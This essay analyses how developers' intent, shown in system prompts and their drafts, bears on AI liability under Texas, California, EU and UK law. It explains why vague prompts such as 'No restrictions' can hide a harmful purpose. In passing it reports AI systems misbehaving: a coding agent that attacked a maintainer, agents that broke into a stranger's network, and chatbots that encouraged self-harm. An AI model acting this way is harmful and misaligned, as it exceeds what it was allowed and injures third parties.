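Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding tools that make it easy for people to claim they did not know how a machine would interpret their instructions. The moral argument behind this recommendation goes further than their data. A person who chooses vague words so that she can later deny responsibility must already expect something she will need to deny, so her choice shows that she was aware of the risk. If the risk was substantial and unjustified, she was at least reckless. She also wrongs the user or model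 developer she sets up to take the blame for something she was willing to let happen.

The experiments only partly support the idea that people choose vagueness for this reason. Köbis and colleagues predicted that more participants would delegate when the tool was vague, but about half delegated with each tool. Vagueness did make cheating easier for people who were already using the dial. Bartling and Fischbacher have better evidence of deliberate evasion, because delegation more than tripled when punishment became possible, but their participants were choosing whether to delegate, not how clearly to express themselves.

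Someone who writes a vague prompt without knowing how the model will respond may be less bad than someone who explicitly orders it to lie, because she leaves room for an honest result. The participant who would "not be too sad" to earn more might also have been content with 35 cents. But someone who has tried the prompt and seen the model lie every time knows that an honest result is very unlikely. If she keeps the vague wording to get the lies, she has the same purpose as someone who orders them.

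A more serious difficulty is that most vague instructions are innocent. Nobody can list everything users may ask a writing tool to do, and "Nothing is off limits" is a quick way to tell a model not to be prudish. The author of a vague prompt is to blame for evasion only if they chose the vague wording for that purpose, which is rarely clear from the finished prompt.

Earlier drafts of a system prompt might show what the developer intended. Suppose the developer of a ghostwriting app first wrote, "Write letters that frighten debtors into paying." After a colleague warned her that the line would look terrible in court, she replaced it with "Nothing is off limits" and kept advertising to moneylenders. The new sentence is milder, but the reason for the change makes her more blameworthy, because she understood the objection and dealt only with the risk of getting caught. Another developer might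 write the same sentence after trying to list every kind of scene that crime novelists write and finding the list too long. The finished prompts would be identical, but only the first developer would be hiding a harmful purpose.

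## Laws that require intent and laws that do without it

Two app developers can write the same permissive instruction, one to hide a harmful purpose and the other to save time. Most of Texas's new AI rules depend on that difference in intent. Intent matters much less in Europe, where a developer can break the rules through what her product does and what she failed to do about it. A system prompt is useful evidence of the developer's intent under most of the Texas rules, and of her product's behavior or her failure to address it under the European ones.

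### The Texas bans

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect on 1 January 2026. Ferraro and Saber (2025), in *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation*, describe it as a law that bans only a few intentional harms but gives the state more power to investigate. These are the main bans that require intent, with the relevant words from the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*:

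| What the Act bans | Words on intent |
|---|---|
| AI systems that push people towards self-harm, violence or crime | "intentionally aims to incite or encourage" |
| AI systems that violate constitutional rights | "with the sole intent" |
| AI systems that discriminate against a protected group | "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate" |
| AI systems for making child sexual abuse images or illegal sexual deepfakes | "with the sole intent of producing, assisting or aiding in producing, or distributing" |
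| Chatbots that imitate a child in sexual conversations | "intentionally develop or distribute" |
| Social scoring by public bodies | "with the intent to calculate or assign a social score" |

Some of the Act's other duties have no mental element. For example, a government agency must tell consumers that they are dealing with an AI system, and an agency that forgets to do so has broken the rule.

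The word "sole" makes the ban on sexual images very narrow. A site that does nothing except undress people in photographs would probably fall under it. A photo editor that sells undressing alongside background removal might not, even if nearly all its customers come for the undressing, because its developer could claim two aims. A few lines about backgrounds in her system prompt would be evidence of the second aim. A judge could disregard an aim that was obviously a pretence, but the state would have to prove the pretence.

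The Texas Act's ban on encouraging self-harm and crime applies only if such encouragement was an aim, though it need not have been the sole aim. If Adam Raine's parents proved that OpenAI consciously risked users' lives, they might win punitive damages in California, but they would not have shown a breach of this ban. A family also could not sue under the Texas Act, because it leaves enforcement almost entirely to the state's attorney general.

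Even a developer with a clear criminal purpose might fall outside the ban because of its wording. The ban covers systems that aim to "incite or encourage" crime. Lawmakers included "assisting or aiding" in the ban on sexual images but not in this one. In the version of the ghostwriting app whose developer advertises to illegal moneylenders, she wants the threats, but her customers had probably decided to threaten people before they opened the app. She could therefore argue that she had only assisted them. The attorney general could reply that promising "letters that get paid" is encouragement.

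### Investigations and defences in Texas

The attorney general can start an investigation after receiving a complaint through an official website. He may then demand a "high-level description" of the system's purpose, intended use, training data and outputs. He may also ask how the company measures performance, what limitations it knows about, and how it monitors the product and protects users after release. The list does not mention system prompts, but it ends with any other documents reasonably necessary for the investigation. That last item is probably the most useful for proving intent, because a description written by a company's lawyers for an investigator is unlikely to reveal a bad purpose, whereas the prompt and its earlier versions were written before the investigation began.

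Before suing, the attorney general must give the company written notice and wait 60 days. If the company fixes the violation in that time, documents how it did so and changes its internal policies where necessary, the attorney general cannot sue. This arrangement is sensible for a technical fault but odd in a law about intent, because a developer who meant to encourage crime can avoid a penalty by stopping within the 60 days. If the developer doesn't stop, the penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for a curable violation, $80,000 to $200,000 for an incurable one, and up to $40,000 a day for a continuing one.

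The Act also gives defendants two unusual defences. Under one, a company is not liable if "another person" used its system in a way the Act prohibits. This defence most obviously protects a model developer whose customer wrote the harmful prompt, and an app developer may try to use it when a complaint is about what her users did.

The second defence protects a company that discovers its own violation through testing, through feedback or, if it follows a recognised risk-management framework, through an internal review. In most of the cases described earlier, a test result showing harm would hurt the company by proving what it knew, but in Texas the same result might protect it. That gives developers a welcome reason to test, but the provision does not expressly require them to act on what they find. A court may be reluctant to protect a developer who found the fault and kept selling the product,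 even though the wording would support the defence.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's AB 316, which LASST cites in its lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in, removes the defence that the AI acted autonomously. Under the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, no defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the system can use that defence. The law creates no new offence and does not change what a claimant has to prove about anyone's state of mind. The bill's author wanted to ensure accountability after chatbots had coaxed children into self-harm or suicide, according to the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025).

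Defendants keep every other defence, including evidence about causation and foreseeability. They can also argue that somebody else was partly at fault, according to a summary by AGORA, a database of AI laws. OpenAI could therefore still blame Adam Raine's "misuse" of ChatGPT, or deny that the chatbot caused his death. California also keeps its ordinary rule that people are responsible for their wilful acts and for injuries they cause through lack of ordinary care, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee summarised it in its analysis of the bill.

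The law firm Baker Botts calls the change "narrow but targeted", and the case of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh shows how narrow it could be. If Shambaugh sued in California, the agent's operator could not use the defense that the agent had acted by itself. But if Shambaugh alleged a deliberate attack, he would have to prove that it was deliberate, and the operator could still say, "I never told it to attack anyone." The operator could also argue that nobody would have expected a coding agent to research a maintainer's character. This argument is close to the barred defense, since the attack was hard to foresee largely because the agent chose it. Judges will have to decide how much evidence of autonomy a defendant may introduce to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

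The system prompt would be important to that decision, because the instruction "Don't stand down" makes a public quarrel easier to foresee, whether or not the person who wrote it wanted one.

### Manipulation under the EU AI Act

Since February 2025, the European Union has banned AI systems that use subliminal, deceptive or "purposefully manipulative" techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of substantially changing how people behave. The ban applies only if the technique seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to make a decision they otherwise would not have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

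The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* apply the word "purposefully" to the technique, not to the company's state of mind. The ban can therefore apply even if a model learned to manipulate people from its training data without anyone wanting it to. In the Commission's example, a provider that built a chatbot to promote healthy living may be in breach if the chatbot drives vulnerable users to exercise without rest or water and one could have a heart attack.

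A regulator can therefore satisfy this part of the test by proving either an objective or an effect. A system prompt instructing a companion app to make lonely users afraid of leaving would be excellent evidence of the objective. Without such an instruction, the regulator could look for evidence of the effect by testing the app and studying what happened to its users.

Under the Commission's guidelines, which do not bind the courts, a system should fall outside the ban if any manipulation is incidental and the provider has taken suitable precautions. The Commission also wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly, because breaking one can cost a company €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

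### The EU's nudification ban

A newer EU ban has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). It covers AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, or that make child sexual abuse material. Under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the defendant's role determines whether the ban depends on purpose or on missing safeguards.

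A provider, meaning whoever puts the system on the market under its own name, can break the ban in either of two ways:

- Making such images is the system's "intended purpose".
- The images are "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that needs no significant technical modification, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent them and to correct misuse.

A deployer, meaning someone who uses another company's system, breaks the ban only if they use the system in order to make such images. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the ban does not cover images a deployer generates by accident. An app developer who writes a system prompt and sells the result under her own brand would normally be a provider, so she could not rely on that exception.

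The AI Act also defines "intended purpose" narrowly, as the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. A secret prompt that told a model to undress anyone might not count as any of these, and a careful provider could leave that use out of its advertising. The second route largely closes this gap, because a system that undresses people on request and has no working safeguards is unlawful however the provider advertises it.

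The lawmakers list "safe prompt design" among the possible safeguards, alongside refusal training, filters and systems for detecting abuse. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, highlights the same measure. Under the ban, safeguards are adequate only if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely. A regulator may therefore judge a prompt mainly by whether it works. Writing "never undress real people" would not be enough if the model regularly failed to follow it.

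The ban does not cover pictures that reveal no intimate parts, so many of Grok's bikini images might have been lawful under this rule, although Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a law-firm memo, connects the ban with the investigations into Grok. The standard a safeguard has to meet is also uncertain. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026), a Swedish news report.

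### Tools for making child abuse images in the UK

The UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) creates a criminal offence that combines purpose with an objective test. In England and Wales, it will be a crime "to make or adapt a thing for use for creating" child sexual abuse images, or for helping to create them. It will also be a crime to possess or supply such a thing. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Scotland and Northern Ireland have matching provisions.

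The words "for use for" describe what the thing is meant to do, so a general image model would not be illegal just because abusers had misused it. The offence does not specify what mental state the maker must have had. English courts usually presume that Parliament meant to require a guilty mind when a serious offence does not mention one, as the House of Lords held in *Sweet v. Parsley* (1970). Prosecutors would therefore probably have to prove that the maker intended this use.

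Suppliers are easier to convict. Once prosecutors have proved that the thing was made or adapted for this use, the supplier must prove that she "did not know, and did not have cause to suspect" what it was. A supplier who honestly missed obvious signs could therefore go to prison. A company's managers are personally guilty only if they consented to the offence or connived at it.

"Thing" includes a program, a service and "information in electronic form". A system prompt written to make a model produce abuse images could arguably be an illegal thing even before anyone ran it. A prompt containing the words "no restrictions" would be much harder to prosecute, because most people who write that intend some other use.

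The Act received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* page. The official text still marks the offence as prospective, meaning it is not yet in force and nobody can be prosecuted for it.

### The argument for objective standards

Many legal rules depend on the intention of whoever caused the harm. AI programs do not have intentions as people do, so a company that replaced its staff with programs might escape rules that had applied to the staff. To prevent this, the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that the law should hold programs to objective standards. An objective standard compares what someone did with what a reasonable person would have done, or makes her liable for the harm however careful she was. In practice, the people and companies behind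 the programs would have a duty to reduce risk.

Ayres and Balkin use defamation as an example. American law requires public figures to prove actual malice because people might otherwise be too frightened to discuss public affairs. A program cannot be frightened, so they compare a defamatory chatbot to a badly designed product instead of a careless journalist. This reasoning is persuasive for the program but less so for its developer, who can be frightened. A company facing large claims might train its model to refuse all questions about politicians, and its users would lose accurate answers along with false ones.

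Peter Henderson, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Mark Lemley reached a more cautious view in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023), which examines defamation, help with crime, and deaths that follow a model's advice. The first two often require a guilty state of mind. The law doesn't recognise one in a model, and the developer's staff usually know nothing about the particular reply. A user who asked for help with a crime may be the only person with the necessary intent, and a user who asked an innocent question lacks it too. Henderson and his colleagues oppose blanket immunity for AI companies, but they expect liability to depend heavily on technical details and warn courts to consider which designs their rulings will encourage.

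A system prompt can fill part of the gap these writers describe, because a person wrote it. The Texas bans avoid the puzzle about machine intentions because they concern the intentions of the people who develop and deploy the system. The bans' weakness is that most harm comes from developers who wanted something other than harm, such as more subscribers.

The SAFE AI Act, a US discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). A company whose agents broke into a stranger's network, as OpenAI's did, could then be liable even if every instruction showed that its staff had not wanted this. The draft had one Republican backer and was not law as of 4 December.

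### What an intent requirement protects

The best reason to keep intent in the law is that almost any misuse of a general-purpose model is foreseeable. A kidnapper and a novelist can use the same model to write a ransom note. If foreseeing misuse were enough for liability, the developer would have to block both uses or be liable for the kidnapper's. In *Sony*, the US Supreme Court protected makers of video recorders from a similar result. *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026), which the campaign group AlgorithmWatch wrote while the EU was negotiating its nudification ban, agrees that holding a company liable for "every conceivable use" of its product would cause serious problems.

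Intent also separates the worst conduct from ordinary failure. Someone who sells moneylenders a tool for making threats has acted differently from someone who forgot to install a filter. A law that gives both the same penalty and label obscures this difference, which matters most when the penalty is prison.

The first argument works well against liability for foreseeable harm alone, but the EU's ban requires more than that. A provider that did not intend the images breaches the ban only if it also lacked reasonable safeguards, which is close to what AlgorithmWatch wanted. The ban also covers a small class of images that few legitimate products need to generate. A similar rule for "harmful text" would be far more dangerous to general-purpose tools, because nobody could list in advance what a reasonable filter should block.

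The second argument is about punishment and is not a reason to deny victims a remedy. A woman whose neighbour has used an app to make fake nude images of her needs the app to stop, whatever its developer intended. It would be reasonable to order a careless developer to fix her product or pay compensation, and to reserve prison and the highest fines for developers who knew what would happen or wanted it to.

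### One prompt under two laws

Suppose a developer sells a photo-editing app in Texas and the EU with this system prompt: "Edit the photograph exactly as the user asks. No restrictions." She built it for costume designers, who were tired of tools that blocked edits to an actor's clothes. Some users upload pictures of their neighbours and ask for nude versions, which the app produces.

In Texas the developer has not broken the ban on sexual deepfakes, because making them was not her sole intent. That remains true after complaints arrive, since knowing about the images does not make producing them her only aim. In the EU she was probably in breach on the first day of sale, before anyone had complained, because any competent developer could foresee such requests after the Grok scandal, and the app reliably grants them and has nothing to prevent them.

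Changing the facts changes the two results independently:

| Facts | Texas | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Built for costume designers, no safeguards | No breach | Breach |
| The same, with a filter that reliably blocks nudes of real people | No breach | No breach |
| Built both for costume designers and for people who want to undress strangers, no safeguards | Probably no breach | Breach |
| Built only to undress strangers, but the underlying model always refuses | Possible breach | Probably no breach |

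Texas law is stricter than EU law only in the last row. The Texas ban covers developing or distributing a system with the forbidden intent, so the state may not need to show that the system ever made an image, although the developer would have 60 days to fix the violation. The EU ban covers a system "that generates or manipulates" such images, and this developer's system does neither.

In Texas, "No restrictions" is weak evidence of intent because a developer could write it for costume designers as well as for voyeurs. In the EU, it is evidence that the developer left out one of the safeguards lawmakers listed. She could argue that the model behaved the same without those words, but that would hardly help her, since she would still be selling an app with no effective safeguard.

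### Whether intent rules reward silence

A law that requires intent gives developers a reason to write less down. Suppose a developer drafts the instruction "Write letters that frighten debtors into paying" and then replaces it with "Nothing is off limits". The draft is a record of her purpose. If she had only talked the wording through with a colleague, the state would have just the final instruction, but the letters would frighten their recipients as much. The incentive affects decent companies too, because lawyers may advise engineers not to record their worries about a product, and then nobody has to address those worries.

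A developer can avoid leaving written evidence of her intent only up to a point. If a vague prompt does not produce the harmful behaviour, she has to write a clearer one or train the model to behave that way, which also leaves records. Deleting files is risky once she expects a lawsuit. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, an American judge can tell jurors to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to a party that destroyed them to keep them from the other side. But the rule does not apply to reasons she never wrote down.

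Having no written record can also hurt an honest developer. In *Quoine*, Maxime Boonen's explanation of his strange price persuaded the judge partly because the history of his changes supported it. A developer who wrote "No restrictions" in a system prompt for costume designers will want to show an investigator the designers' emails about refusals. Texas law gives companies another reason to keep records. A company that wants to show it cured a violation must supply documents, and one that relies on its own testing will need the results.

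Objective rules create a stronger incentive to keep records. An EU provider that did not intend the images must have safeguards that demonstrably work, which is hard to show without dated tests. Avoiding the subject gains the provider little, because the rules cover what it could reasonably have foreseen. Companies may produce documents for show, such as a long safety prompt that barely affects the model, but a regulator can guard against that by running the product itself.

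Lawmakers who want to keep an intent requirement could reduce the incentive to stay silent by requiring app developers to save every version of a system prompt, with its date and author. This would add little work, since software teams already track changes to their code this way. The records would not include spoken conversations, but an investigator could see, for example, who deleted a line about frightening debtors.
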